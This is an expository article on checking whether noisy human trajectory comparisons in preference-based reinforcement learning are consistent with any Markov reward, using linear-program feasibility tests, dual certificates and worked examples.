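# Testing whether noisy trajectory comparisons are consistent with any Markov reward function

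## What it means for comparisons to fit a Markov reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment one step at a time and learns to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number assigned to each step, and the rule for assigning it is hard to design by hand. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a walking robot, whose reward must combine speed, energy use and an upright torso into a single number. In preference-based reinforcement learning, people instead compare two recordings of the agent's behavior and say which they prefer. An algorithm fits a reward function to many such answers, and the agent trains on the fitted reward.

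Most of this work assumes that the reward is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. Kim and colleagues doubt this assumption because the state often leaves out something that matters to the task, and because a person watching a clip may judge later moments in light of earlier ones. Some preferences are inconsistent with every Markov reward, and a set of comparisons can reveal this.

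### Trajectories, returns and labels

A decision process without a reward consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a start state, and a rule, possibly random, for which state comes next. The rule is Markov because the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. This property of the environment doesn't limit what people may want from the agent.

A trajectory is a finite sequence of states and actions, and a segment is a trajectory cut from a longer one. Given a reward function r, the return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later steps counting for less if there is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

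G(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 1 this is a plain sum. A comparison consists of two trajectories and a label that records which one the labeler chose.

People do not always answer the same question the same way, so most methods model choices as probabilistic. They usually use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of choosing τ over τ′ is 1 / (1 + exp(−(G(τ) − G(τ′)))). Equal returns give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, generalize this model by using a non-decreasing link function g, with g(x) + g(−x) = 1, to turn the difference in utility into a probability. A logistic g gives the Bradley-Terry model, and a step function gives a labeler who always chooses the trajectory with higher utility.

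### The hypothesis

Without noise, a set of comparisons fits a Markov reward if some function r of state and action assigns a strictly higher return to the trajectory the labeler chose than to the other one in every comparison. The inequality must be strict because a reward of zero everywhere would otherwise fit any set of comparisons.

Saying that comparisons fit a Markov reward means only that at least one such reward exists. If one reward fits, many do, because multiplying it by a positive number changes no comparison, and neither does adding a constant to the reward at every step when the two trajectories are equally long. There is no need to find the reward the labeler has in mind. The claim also covers only the comparisons collected, so a labeler with thoroughly non-Markov preferences can produce a small set of labels that some Markov reward fits.

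A small example shows how the hypothesis can fail. The agent starts in state s₀ and picks action 1 or action 2. Either way it moves to state s₁, where it again picks 1 or 2, and then the episode ends. There are four trajectories: 11, 12, 21 and 22. The labeler wants the two actions to differ, and so prefers 12 to 11 and 21 to 22. No Markov reward gives both preferences:

- 12 over 11 requires r(s₀, 1) + γ r(s₁, 2) > r(s₀, 1) + γ r(s₁, 1), so r(s₁, 2) > r(s₁, 1).
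- 21 over 22 requires r(s₀, 2) + γ r(s₁, 1) > r(s₀, 2) + γ r(s₁, 2), so r(s₁, 1) > r(s₁, 2).

The example comes from Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021). *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* compares it to the logical function XOR ("one or the other but not both") and notes that no choice of γ removes the contradiction. With four trajectories, the contradiction is easy to see. A linear program can check larger sets for contradictions.

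When labels are noisy, any single label might be a slip, so the hypothesis has to be about the labeler's stable preferences or about choice probabilities. Drago and colleagues (2026) define the compatible reward set as all the rewards that, with a given link function, reproduce the labeler's choice probabilities for every pair of trajectories. The hypothesis is then that this set is not empty, which is stricter than requiring a reward that ranks each pair correctly. Suppose a different labeler picks 12 over 11 in 90% of showings and 22 over 21 in 60%. A Markov reward can rank both pairs correctly by making action 2 worth more in s₁. But with γ = 1 both probabilities depend on the same quantity, r(s₁, 2) − r(s₁, 1), and under the Bradley-Terry model 90% requires a difference of about 2.2 while 60% requires about 0.4, so no Markov reward produces both. The mismatch may have nothing to do with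 history, however. The second pair may just be harder to tell apart on screen, in which case one link function does not fit both pairs, so a test that assumes a link function also tests that assumption.

### Two weaker hypotheses

We can drop the Markov assumption and still suppose that the labeler's preferences come from numbers. The first way is to suppose only that there is a trajectory utility, which assigns one number to each whole trajectory and always gives the preferred trajectory the higher number. In the running example, a utility that assigns 1 to trajectories 12 and 21 and 0 to trajectories 11 and 22 fits the preferences.

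The existence of a trajectory utility is a weak requirement, because with noise-free labels only a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, can rule it out. The earlier *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, by Drago, Mussi and Metelli, points out that when a preference relation ranks all trajectories, ties allowed, one can put them in order and number them. The same method works for a partial set of comparisons as long as it contains no cycle. The running example has no cycle, so looking only for inconsistent answers would not flag it.

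The second way is to suppose that a history-dependent reward exists, one that still pays out step by step but may look back at everything so far. This sounds like a stronger claim than the first. It isn't, provided the memory is unlimited. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, take any utility u defined on histories of every length and let the reward for a step be the change in utility that the step brings:

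r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h is the history so far, t is the new step and h·t is the history with that step added. Summing the rewards along a trajectory cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the utility of the whole trajectory minus the utility of the empty history. So the two weaker hypotheses are either both true or both false. Bowling and colleagues note that computing such a reward in general requires a complete memory of the past, which a bounded agent may not have.

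### "Markov" depends on what counts as the state

In the running example, a Markov reward can express the labeler's preference if we split s₁ into two states, "s₁ after action 1" and "s₁ after action 2". The reward is 1 for taking action 2 in the first state or action 1 in the second, and 0 otherwise. It depends only on the current state and action, and it fits both comparisons. The split doesn't change how the environment behaves or what the labeler prefers.

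The same approach works in general. *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2012) describes "expanded states", which add to each ordinary state enough information about the past to make the reward history-independent. Possible state sequences in the original and expanded processes match one to one and earn the same rewards. In the limit, the state contains the entire history. No two trajectories then end in the same state unless they differ only in the final action, and the reward for that last step can be any number. Every set of labels without a cycle therefore fits, and the Markov hypothesis is then equivalent to the weak hypothesis about trajectory utilities.

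Someone's preferences can therefore be called Markov or non-Markov only with respect to a specified set of states. Abel and colleagues treat the state space as fixed in advance, which is reasonable when an engineer has already built the agent and must supply a reward for it. They leave open whether the state space should change once rewards are allowed to depend on history.

A reward can depend on some of the history without depending on all of it. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes a finite device that runs alongside the environment, changes its internal state as events occur, and sets the reward based on that state. The reward is then Markov in the combined state of the environment and the device. A device with one internal state can express any Markov reward. The running example needs two states, one for each possible first action.

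Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, write the reward as R(s, a, h), where h is hidden information that builds up along the trajectory. They suggest that h may be a feature of the environment that the labeler can see but the state omits, or something in the labeler, such as a mood or a bias left by what they have already watched. The formula is the same in both cases, so comparisons that rule out a Markov reward are not enough by themselves to tell which is right. This makes a large practical difference, because a missing feature calls for a better state, while an effect in the labeler calls for a better model of the labeler.

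### Versions of the hypothesis

Even with the states settled, "some Markov reward fits" can mean several things, depending on the discount and on whether the reward may vary with time. The main versions follow, from most to least restrictive, with small examples that use a single state, two actions a and b, and two-step trajectories.

1. **Stationary reward, known discount.** One function r(s, a) applies at every step, and γ is fixed beforehand. The standard model that Kim and colleagues set out to improve on is of this kind, with γ = 1 within each segment. A labeler who prefers ab to ba already contradicts it, since the two have the same sum.
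2. **Stationary reward, unknown discount.** Some γ between 0 and 1 has to work, and it may be chosen along with the reward. Preferring ab to ba is now fine: take γ = 0.9 and make a worth more than b. A labeler who prefers ab to both aa and bb still contradicts it, because the first preference needs b to be worth more than a and the second needs the reverse.
3. **Stage-dependent reward.** Each time step has its own function of state and action, as in the setting of Drago and colleagues (2026). Rewarding a at the first step and b at the second handles the last case. The discount no longer matters, because any factor γ, γ² and so on can be folded into the reward for that step.

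Labels that rule out the third version also rule out the first two, but the converse does not hold. Two simulated tasks from Early and colleagues show the difference. In both, the state records only the agent's position. In the Timer task, a treasure zone gives a reward of −1 per step up to time 50 and +1 per step after that. A stage-dependent reward on positions can represent this, but a stationary one cannot. In the Key task, the treasure gives a reward only if the agent has first picked up a key elsewhere, so making the reward depend on time does not help.

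In another version, Bowling and colleagues let the discount depend on the current step, so that some actions make the future count for less than others. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had argued for this kind of flexibility with an example whose utilities fit no fixed discount but satisfy his axioms of rational preference. In the running example's environment, this version can represent a labeler who is indifferent between 11 and 12 but prefers 21 to 22, because setting the discount after action 1 in s₀ to zero removes the effect of the second action. A stage-dependent reward can't represent those preferences, since swapping the second action changes the total by the same amount whatever the first action was. The running example itself still doesn't fit, because a discount can shrink the difference between the two actions in s₁, even to nothing,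 but can't reverse it.

A test report should therefore specify the state space, the discount (or the range of discounts allowed), and whether the reward may depend on the time step. If it may, testing segments cut from the middle of longer recordings also requires knowing the time step at which each segment began.

### What a wrong choice costs

Suppose the labeler of the running example compares 12 with 11 thirty times and 21 with 22 ten times, always choosing 12 and 21. We fit a Markov reward to these forty labels with the Bradley-Terry model. The data can influence only the difference in reward between the two actions in s₁. Thirty of the forty labels favor action 2 there, so the fitted model gives action 2 a 75% chance in either pair. It therefore predicts that the labeler will choose 22 over 21 three times in four, although the labeler chose 21 every time. An agent trained on this reward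 always takes action 2 in s₁. The data give it no guidance in s₀, so it may well settle on 22, one of the two outcomes the labeler rejected. If the counts were swapped, the model would favor action 1 in s₁ instead, because the fitted reward treats how often each pair was shown as evidence of what the labeler wants.

It is harder to say how much this matters with real people. Kim and colleagues trained agents on human labels and compared a Markov reward with their own model, which looks back over the segment and also weights some moments more than others. On AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot finds its way through a maze, agents averaged 20.16 with the Markov reward and 49.35 with their model. On tasks with a robot arm, the averages were much closer, at 72.81 and 74.66. Another history-dependent model they tested, based on the work of Early and colleagues, averaged 24.29 on the maze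 and 68.69 on the arm, which was worse than the Markov reward. The large gain on the maze can't be credited to history dependence alone, because the weighting and the network architecture changed too. Nobody checked whether some Markov reward could have fitted the labels.

The opposite mistake is to drop the Markov assumption when it would have held, which greatly increases the data needed. Drago and colleagues (2026) observe that a learner that allows any trajectory utility must see each trajectory in at least one comparison, because nothing learned about one trajectory carries over to another. With S states, A actions and H steps, there are (SA)^H sequences of state-action pairs, or about 10³² for 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps. Even with a fixed start state and deterministic transitions, there are 4²⁰ trajectories, about a trillion.

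Markov rewards avoid this exponential growth because what a labeler reveals about one state-action pair applies wherever that pair occurs. For noise-free labels and comparisons chosen in advance, Drago and colleagues prove that the worst case needs at least HSA(SA − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 15,600 in the same example. Choosing each comparison based on earlier answers lowers that bound to the order of HSA log₂(SA), or roughly 4,000. For labels with Bradley-Terry noise, they give a method that needs a number of comparisons proportional to S⁴A⁴H/ε², where ε is the tolerated error in the reward, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how lopsided the choices are. In this example, that is still far more comparisons than any real project could collect, but the number only roughly doubles when the number of steps doubles, whereas for unrestricted utilities doubling the steps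 squares the number of trajectories.

The exponential growth comes from leaving the utility unrestricted, but a reward can depend on earlier steps and still be restricted. *Dueling RL* (2021) studies learning from trajectory preferences when the utility is a linear function of d features of the whole trajectory, which need not be sums over its steps. It obtains learning guarantees for such non-Markov rewards without treating every trajectory as a separate unknown. In the running example, the only feature needed is whether the two actions differ, but someone has to identify that feature first.

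## Checking a set of comparisons with a linear program

A return is a sum of rewards, so ranking one trajectory's return above another's gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. A linear program maximizes a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, and standard software can solve programs with many thousands of inequalities. Checking whether any reward function satisfies all the comparisons is a linear program with one inequality per comparison.

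### The program step by step

Take noise-free labels, finitely many states and actions, a stationary reward and γ = 1. The check has four steps:

1. List the state-action pairs in a fixed order. For each trajectory τ, write a vector ψ(τ) that counts its visits to each pair. If w is the vector of rewards in the same order, the return of τ is w·ψ(τ), meaning each count times its reward, added up.
2. For each comparison i, subtract the counts of the rejected trajectory from those of the preferred one. This gives the difference vector xᵢ. The preferred trajectory has the higher return exactly when w·xᵢ > 0.
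3. Find the w and m that maximize the margin m, subject to w·xᵢ ≥ m for every comparison and −1 ≤ wⱼ ≤ 1 for every state-action pair.
4. If the largest m is positive, w is a Markov reward that fits every comparison. If it is zero, no such reward exists.

The environment's transition rule appears nowhere, so the check needs only the recordings and the labels.

Linear programs can require "at least" but not "more than", so without the margin the zero reward would always pass. With the margin, the zero reward achieves only m = 0. Doubling every reward doubles every margin, so without the limits on w, m could grow without bound whenever some reward fits. Any reward outside the limits can be scaled down to meet them without changing any comparison. An equivalent version drops the limits and requires w·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every comparison, and the solver then reports "infeasible" when no Markov reward fits.

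Solvers round their numbers, typically to about one part in a million, so a reported margin of 10⁻⁹ may be zero. Undiscounted counts are whole numbers, so a doubtful case is easy to repeat in exact arithmetic. A margin of zero also doesn't show how bad the misfit is. One contradictory pair among ten thousand comparisons gives a margin of zero, and so does a labeler who constantly contradicts every Markov reward. Measuring the misfit takes a different program, such as the quadratic one of Drago and colleagues.

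An answer of "equally good" enters as an equality, w·xᵢ = 0, which is a demanding condition. Suppose someone calls trajectories 11, 12 and 21 equally good and prefers each of them to 22. The tie between 11 and 12 makes the two actions worth the same in s₁, and the tie between 11 and 21 does the same in s₀. Trajectory 22 must then have the same return as the others, so the check fails. Without the ties, any reward that favors action 1 in both states would fit. If "equally good" might just mean "I can't decide", leaving those answers out is safer.

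### The running example

The four trajectories have these visit counts:

| Trajectory | (s₀, 1) | (s₀, 2) | (s₁, 1) | (s₁, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 21 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 22 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Preferring 12 to 11 gives x₁ = (0, 0, −1, 1), and preferring 21 to 22 gives x₂ = (0, 0, 1, −1). The program is to maximize m subject to

w₄ − w₃ ≥ m
w₃ − w₄ ≥ m

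with every entry of w between −1 and 1. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2m, so m can't be positive. The zero reward achieves m = 0, which is therefore the largest margin, and no Markov reward fits. The equal weights used in the addition are a certificate of infeasibility.

If the labeler had preferred 22 to 21, the second inequality would have been the same as the first, and the largest margin would have been 2, with w₃ = −1 and w₄ = 1.

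### Size and running time

With S states and A actions, the linear program has SA + 1 unknowns, one for the reward of each state-action pair plus the margin. For ten states, four actions and a thousand comparisons, it has 41 unknowns and a thousand inequalities, and a laptop solves it in well under a second.

The classic guarantee on running time, from Khachiyan's ellipsoid method, allows more arithmetic operations when the numbers take more bits to write down (Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). Visit counts are small whole numbers, but discounted counts can be long. With γ = 0.99, a visit at step 99 has a weight with 198 decimal places. In November 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm whose number of operations depends only on the number of unknowns and inequalities. Kalai (2026) also describes this result in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False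 and Other Big News*. It improves the worst-case guarantee for the feasibility check but makes little difference to the small programs above, which were already easy.

### Which tasks a Markov reward can express

Abel and colleagues developed the trajectory program and two others to study what a designer can convey to an agent through a Markov reward. They define a task in three ways, two of which concern policies, which are rules that pick an action in each state.

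- A set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy is optimal from the start state and every other policy is worse. A looser version lets the acceptable policies differ in value as long as each beats every unacceptable one.
- An ordering of policies, possibly partial, which the expected returns from the start state must match.
- An ordering of trajectories of a given length, possibly partial, which their returns must match.

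A set of comparisons without cycles is a partial ordering of trajectories, so the third definition is the relevant one here.

Their Theorem 4.1 states that for each type of task, there is an environment and a task of that type that no Markov reward expresses. The running example, or its counterpart for policies, proves all three cases. A more natural example is a grid in which the agent should always move in the same direction, but any of the four directions is acceptable. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes those four policies better than all others. A less interesting failure occurs when two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. They have the same return under every reward, so no reward can rank one above the other. Similarly, if a preferred trajectory and a rejected one have identical visit counts, their difference vector is zero, and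 that one comparison makes the check fail.

Theorem 4.3 and Corollary 4.4 show that, for all three types, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a suitable reward if there is one and otherwise reports that there is none. Policies require more work than trajectories. The program needs the expected number of visits to each state-action pair, and therefore the transition probabilities, and there may be far too many unacceptable policies to list. Abel and colleagues avoid listing them all by comparing the acceptable policies only with those that differ from one of them in a single state. This is enough because a series of single-state improvements leads from any unacceptable policy to an optimal one, and the series must pass through one of these neighbors. Trajectories need only one inequality per comparison. The trajectory inequality printed in the paper's appendix has the sign of the margin reversed,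 but the pseudocode for policies has the correct sign.

These algorithms may return fractional rewards such as 0.37. If rewards must instead come from a fixed finite set, Theorem 4.5 shows that the problem becomes NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a problem of ordering policies with rewards of 0 or 1. Each true-or-false variable gets two states, one for the variable and one for its negation, and the required preferences force exactly one of the two to have reward 1. Each clause becomes a preference that holds only if one of its terms is true. The same construction works for undiscounted trajectories that visit the states in turn. So a designer who allows only rewards of −1, 0 and 1 can rely on the linear program when it answers "no" but not when it answers "yes", because the comparisons may require other values.

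The last two results concern several environments with the same states and actions. By Proposition 4.6, one program can search for a single reward that works in all of them by combining their inequalities. By Theorem 4.7, such a reward may not exist even when each environment has a suitable reward of its own. In the first environment of the proof, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it. In the second, these effects are swapped. The same policies then require a high reward for one state in the first environment and for the other state in the second. This example assumes that rewards depend on the state alone. A reward for taking the desired action would work in both environments, though Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards on state-action pairs. The running example is already such a case for comparison data. If 12 over 11 comes from one environment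 and 21 over 22 from another, each set passes the check on its own, but the two together fail.

To estimate how often a task can't be expressed by a Markov reward, Abel and colleagues generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each data point and ran their program on every set. They varied the size of the environment (four states and three actions by default), the discount, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies and how much those policies differed. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable Markov reward. The share of sets that had one fell as the acceptable policies became more numerous or more different, and it was higher under the looser definition, which doesn't require ties. The researchers warn that these trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

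The experiment sampled sets of policies, not orderings of trajectories, so it doesn't show how often a set of trajectory comparisons would fail. Abel and colleagues expect the findings to carry over but did not test this. There are 24 ways to rank the running example's four trajectories without ties, and a Markov reward can produce 8 of them. The reward has to favor one action in each state, which gives four combinations. Each combination determines the best and worst trajectories and leaves two possible orders for the middle two.

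Geometry also explains why the running example fails. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) considers a Markov reward with a threshold that every good policy must reach and every bad policy must fall below. One exists exactly when no weighted average of the good policies' visit vectors equals a weighted average of the bad ones'. Trajectories 12 and 21 have the same average visit counts as 11 and 22, so no threshold can separate the two pairs. Comparisons require less, because each preferred trajectory only needs a higher return than the one it was compared with. They fit a Markov reward if all the difference vectors lie strictly on one side of some plane through the origin.

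Miura also shows that two Markov rewards, each with its own threshold, can express the XOR task. In the running example, we can have action 2 earn 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, and accept a trajectory if its totals are at least 1 and −1, respectively. Only 12 and 21 qualify. A failed check therefore rules out any single Markov reward, but not every objective built from Markov rewards.

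### Discounts, time steps and features

With a known discount, a visit at step t adds γᵗ to the count instead of 1, and the rest of the program stays the same. In the running example, both difference vectors shrink by a factor of γ and still cancel. On long recordings, late visits can add very little. With γ = 0.95, a visit at step 200 adds about 0.00004, so a comparison that depends on such late steps may have a margin too small for the solver to distinguish from zero. Multiplying that difference vector by a large positive number fixes this without changing which rewards fit.

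An unknown discount is harder, because the reward and the discount together determine the order of the trajectories, as *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) sets out. The inequalities then contain products of w and powers of γ, so they are no longer linear in the unknowns. The usual remedy is to choose a list of values for γ and solve one program for each. If any of them has a positive margin, the data fit. If none does, a value between two of those on the list might still work. Take one state, two actions a and b, and three comparisons:

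- aaa over bbb requires a to be worth more than b.
- abb over baa then requires γ + γ² < 1, so γ must be below about 0.618.
- baaa over abbb requires γ + γ² + γ³ > 1, so γ must be above about 0.544.

Someone who tried only the discounts 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.99 would wrongly conclude that no discount works. A finer list can miss only rewards with a small margin, because changing γ by a small amount d changes the largest margin by at most H(H − 1)d for trajectories of H steps.

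A stage-dependent reward needs a separate column for each combination of time step, state and action. With ten states, four actions and twenty steps, there are 800 unknown rewards instead of 40. This doesn't change the result for the running example, because s₀ occurs only at the first step and s₁ only at the second. The same program can also test rewards that depend on any other feature we specify in advance, including parts of the history. For example, if we split s₁ according to the first action, the two difference vectors no longer share any columns, and the largest margin rises from 0 to 2.

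Many methods use a short list of features in place of a table of states and actions. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), the reward of a trajectory is w·Φ, where Φ is its vector of features, and each answer becomes the inequality w·(Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0. This has the same form as before with far fewer unknowns, but the result may mean something different. If the features are sums over steps of quantities that depend on the current state and action, a pass shows that a Markov reward fits, while a failure may only mean that a feature is missing. If the features describe the trajectory as a whole, a pass does not show whether a Markov reward fits. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) suggests one such feature, peak acceleration, as a possible reward term for a driving task, and the peak of a trip is not a sum over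 its steps.

Shi and Knox also choose their questions in a way that makes the check useless as a test. Each answer cuts away part of the set of weights that fit the earlier answers, and they construct the next pair of trajectories so that the cut passes through the middle of the remaining set. Some weights therefore remain whichever way the person answers. This finds weights efficiently if the model is right, but the resulting data pass the check even if the model is wrong.

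### When the reward is a neural network

Most current reward models are neural networks. A trajectory's return is still the sum of the network's outputs, but the outputs are not linear in the network's parameters, so the check is no longer a linear program. Training can still show that a Markov reward fits if it produces a network that takes only the current state and action and ranks every comparison correctly. If training fails, the cause may be the optimizer, the size of the network or the preferences.

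With finitely many states, we can run the linear program on a table of rewards for state-action pairs instead of a network. The table can represent any function of state and action, including any that a network could learn, so no network can fit a set of comparisons that no table fits.

This doesn't work for joint angles or camera images, because two recordings almost never contain exactly the same state, so every set of labels without a cycle passes, as it does when states contain the entire history. To get a meaningful test, we have to restrict the reward. We can group similar states, but the grouping itself may cause a failure. We can also freeze all of a trained network except its last layer. The reward is then linear in the remaining weights, so the check is a linear program again, but a failure rules out only rewards that are linear in the frozen layers' outputs.

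### Estimating a set of feasible rewards

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, use nearly the same inequalities to find a reward for training an agent. (This is a different group from the Kim and colleagues who compared reward models on the maze and the robot arm.) They prefer not to assume a choice model such as Bradley-Terry, so they describe the whole set of rewards compatible with the data and then pick one. The data can be comparisons, expert demonstrations, or both. For demonstrations, they estimate how often the expert visits each state-action pair and keep the rewards under which the expert's behavior is close to optimal. Linear inequalities describe this set too, so they can combine both kinds of data by imposing both lists of inequalities.

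For comparisons, they keep every reward between −1 and 1 that satisfies w·xᵢ ≥ −ε for all i. The tolerance ε is the margin with its sign reversed. When ε is zero or more, the set always contains the zero reward, so it is never empty. When nothing is known about the labeler, they advise starting with a large ε and reducing it until the set becomes trivial or empty. The smallest ε that leaves any reward in the set is −m, where m is the largest margin in the feasibility check, so this procedure is close to the check itself. In the running example with ε = 0.5, the set contains every reward in which the two actions in s₁ differ by at most 0.5. At ε = 0 the two actions must be worth the same, and below zero the set is empty. Someone who stopped at 0.5 would have many rewards and no indication that none of them fits all the comparisons.

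Kim, Zhang and colleagues attribute conflicting comparisons to randomness in people's answers, which the tolerance is meant to absorb, and do not use the procedure to test the Markov assumption. Their experiment could not have revealed a violation of that assumption, because the simulated labeler always chose the trajectory with the higher return under a known Markov reward. The simulated environments had ten states and two actions. With ε = −0.01, the linear program's error fell faster with more data than the error of a method based on the Bradley-Terry model. These conditions suited the linear program, since the labels never conflicted and did not follow the Bradley-Terry model.

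They also prove that a reward from the set will probably agree with new comparisons of the same kind, to within the tolerance. With 1,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, their formula limits the share of new comparisons that break the tolerance to about 4%. However, the proof treats the reward as if someone had chosen it before seeing the data. A bound for a reward fitted to the data would also have to account for the number of state-action pairs.

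Their clearest argument for the linear program is an example with a single state and three actions, where a consistent labeler ranks action 3 above action 2 and action 2 above action 1. Suppose the data never compare 3 with 1, and compare 2 with 1 more than about 40 times as often as 3 with 2. A Bradley-Terry fit with bounded rewards then ranks action 2 first, because it gives more weight to the pair compared more often. The linear program with a positive margin ranks action 3 first after a single comparison of 3 with 2, because repeating a comparison adds no new constraint. For the same reason, one mistaken label counts as much as any number of correct ones, so programs for noisy labels need some slack.

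## Patterns of preference that no Markov reward can produce

When the feasibility check fails, the linear program also returns weights on the comparisons that prove the failure. No Markov reward is consistent with all the comparisons that have positive weight. Such conflicts can arise in several ways, only some of which suggest that the labeler's preferences depend on history.

### What an infeasible program returns

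Every linear program has a dual, with one unknown for each inequality, and most solvers compute both solutions at once. In the dual of the feasibility check, the unknowns are nonnegative weights p₁, …, p_N on the N comparisons, which must add up to 1. The dual minimizes the sum of the absolute values of the entries of p₁x₁ + … + p_N x_N. Its minimum equals the largest margin m.

If the margin is zero, there are therefore weights that make the difference vectors cancel exactly, and these weights are a certificate of infeasibility. In the running example, they are ½ and ½. If the labeler had preferred 22 to 21, both difference vectors would have been (0, 0, −1, 1), and every weighted average of them would have had size 2, the margin found earlier. For the version of the program that requires w·xᵢ ≥ 1, many solvers can return the canceling weights, up to scale, as a "Farkas certificate" or "dual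 ray".

Anyone can check a certificate by adding up the weighted vectors, without trusting the solver. If rounding has made the weights inexact, we can replace them with nearby simple fractions and compute the sum again.

### Gordan's theorem

The general result behind this is a theorem that Paul Gordan published in 1873. As Border (2020), in *Inequalities and alternatives*, states it, exactly one of the following is true of any finite list of vectors x₁, …, x_N:

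1. Some w makes every w·xᵢ positive.
2. Some weights p₁, …, p_N, none negative and not all zero, make p₁x₁ + … + p_N x_N = 0.

It is easy to see that both can't be true. If they were, then

0 = w·(p₁x₁ + … + p_N x_N) = p₁(w·x₁) + … + p_N(w·x_N) > 0,

because every w·xᵢ is positive and at least one weight is too. This is all we need to trust a certificate.

Conversely, a certificate exists whenever no reward fits. Consider all the weighted averages of the difference vectors. If zero isn't among them, let w be the average closest to zero. Every difference vector xᵢ then satisfies w·xᵢ ≥ w·w, because otherwise moving slightly from w toward xᵢ would give an average closer to zero. Since w·w is positive, w is a reward that fits.

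Border also gives a version for vectors with rational entries, in which the weights can be whole numbers. Undiscounted visit counts are whole numbers, so we can treat a certificate as a list of comparisons in which a comparison with weight 3 appears three times. Across the whole list, the winners and the losers have the same total number of visits to each state-action pair. Any Markov reward therefore gives the winners and the losers the same total return, but the labels require each winner to have a higher return than its loser.

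A theorem of Theodore Motzkin extends the same scheme to answers of "equally good". Either trajectory in a tie may count as the winner, but the bag must contain at least one strict preference. In the earlier example, 11, 12 and 21 are tied and all beat 22. A bag can contain the preference for 11 over 22, the tie between 12 and 11, and the tie between 21 and 11. If the winners are 11, 12 and 21 and the losers are 22, 11 and 11, both sides take action 1 twice and action 2 once in each state.

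### Four kinds of certificate

Suppose we drop every comparison that a certificate can do without. What remains is of one of four kinds.

The labeler may give **opposite labels** to the same pair, picking trajectory 12 over 11 on one occasion and 11 over 12 on another. The difference vectors are (0, 0, −1, 1) and (0, 0, 1, −1), which sum to zero. No stable strict preference fits both labels, whatever the reward depends on.

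**A cycle** occurs when the labeler picks 11 over 12, 12 over 21, and 21 over 11. The difference vectors (0, 0, 1, −1), (1, −1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 0, 0) add up to zero, so no Markov reward fits all three choices. No utility over trajectories can fit a cycle either, which also rules out history-dependent rewards.

The running example, 12 over 11 and 21 over 22, is an **exchange violation**. The winners and losers are four different trajectories, but the two winners together contain every state-action pair once, and so do the two losers. Exchanging the second actions of the winners turns them into the losers. A trajectory utility still exists because there is no cycle, but the preferences violate Bowling and colleagues' temporal indifference axiom.

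Suppose there is one state with two actions, a and b, and the labeler picks the trajectory ab over ba. Both trajectories take each action once, so their difference vector is zero, and this single comparison is a certificate that no stationary, undiscounted reward fits. A discounted or stage-dependent reward can still fit, because it can favor taking a first.

Only exchange violations and order effects can be evidence of history dependence, and only if the labels are correct, because labeling mistakes can produce all four kinds of pattern. If the certificate of an infeasible program is a cycle, it is not evidence about whether the reward should depend on history. The solver may return a cycle even when the data also contain an exchange violation, so it is best to look for opposite labels and cycles first, using an ordinary graph search, and then examine what is left separately.

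An exchange violation, too, may refute only some versions of the Markov hypothesis. Slinko (2007), in *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures*, gives an example that we can translate into two-step trajectories with one state and four actions:

- ac over bb
- bc over ad
- bd over cc

The winners and the losers each contain a once, b twice, c twice and d once in total, so no stationary undiscounted reward fits. With γ = 0.9, however, rewards of 1.95 for a, 1 for b, 0 for c and −1.08 for d fit all three comparisons. If we replace bc with cb in the second comparison, discounting no longer works, because the winners and the losers then have the same first actions (a, b and c, in different orders) and the same second actions. When the visits match at every time step, no discounted or stage-dependent reward fits. The running example also has this property.

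### Cancellation conditions

In 1931 Bruno de Finetti studied a form of this problem, asking when a person's judgments of which events are more likely could come from a probability for each event. Probabilities of separate outcomes add up, as rewards do, so an event containing several outcomes resembles a trajectory containing several visits. De Finetti proposed the axiom that if A is more likely than B, then adding the same further outcomes to both leaves A more likely. The question was whether this axiom and a consistent ranking of all events are enough to guarantee that such probabilities exist.

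Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg answered it in *Intuitive Probability on Finite Sets* (1959). It is enough for up to four outcomes but not for five. Conder and Slinko (2004), in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*, write out the counterexample. To see it as a set of trajectories, imagine a course with five gates, numbered 1 to 5, where the agent either picks up a token at each gate or skips it. The state is the number of the gate. The labeler prefers

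- tokens 1 and 3 to tokens 2, 4 and 5,
- tokens 2 and 4 to tokens 1 and 5,
- tokens 2 and 5 to tokens 3 and 4,
- tokens 4 and 5 to token 2.

Tokens 1 and 3 each occur once on each side, and tokens 2, 4 and 5 each occur twice. Each side has four trajectories, so the skips match too. Therefore no Markov reward fits these four preferences, even though they belong to a complete, acyclic ranking of all 32 trajectories that satisfies de Finetti's axiom.

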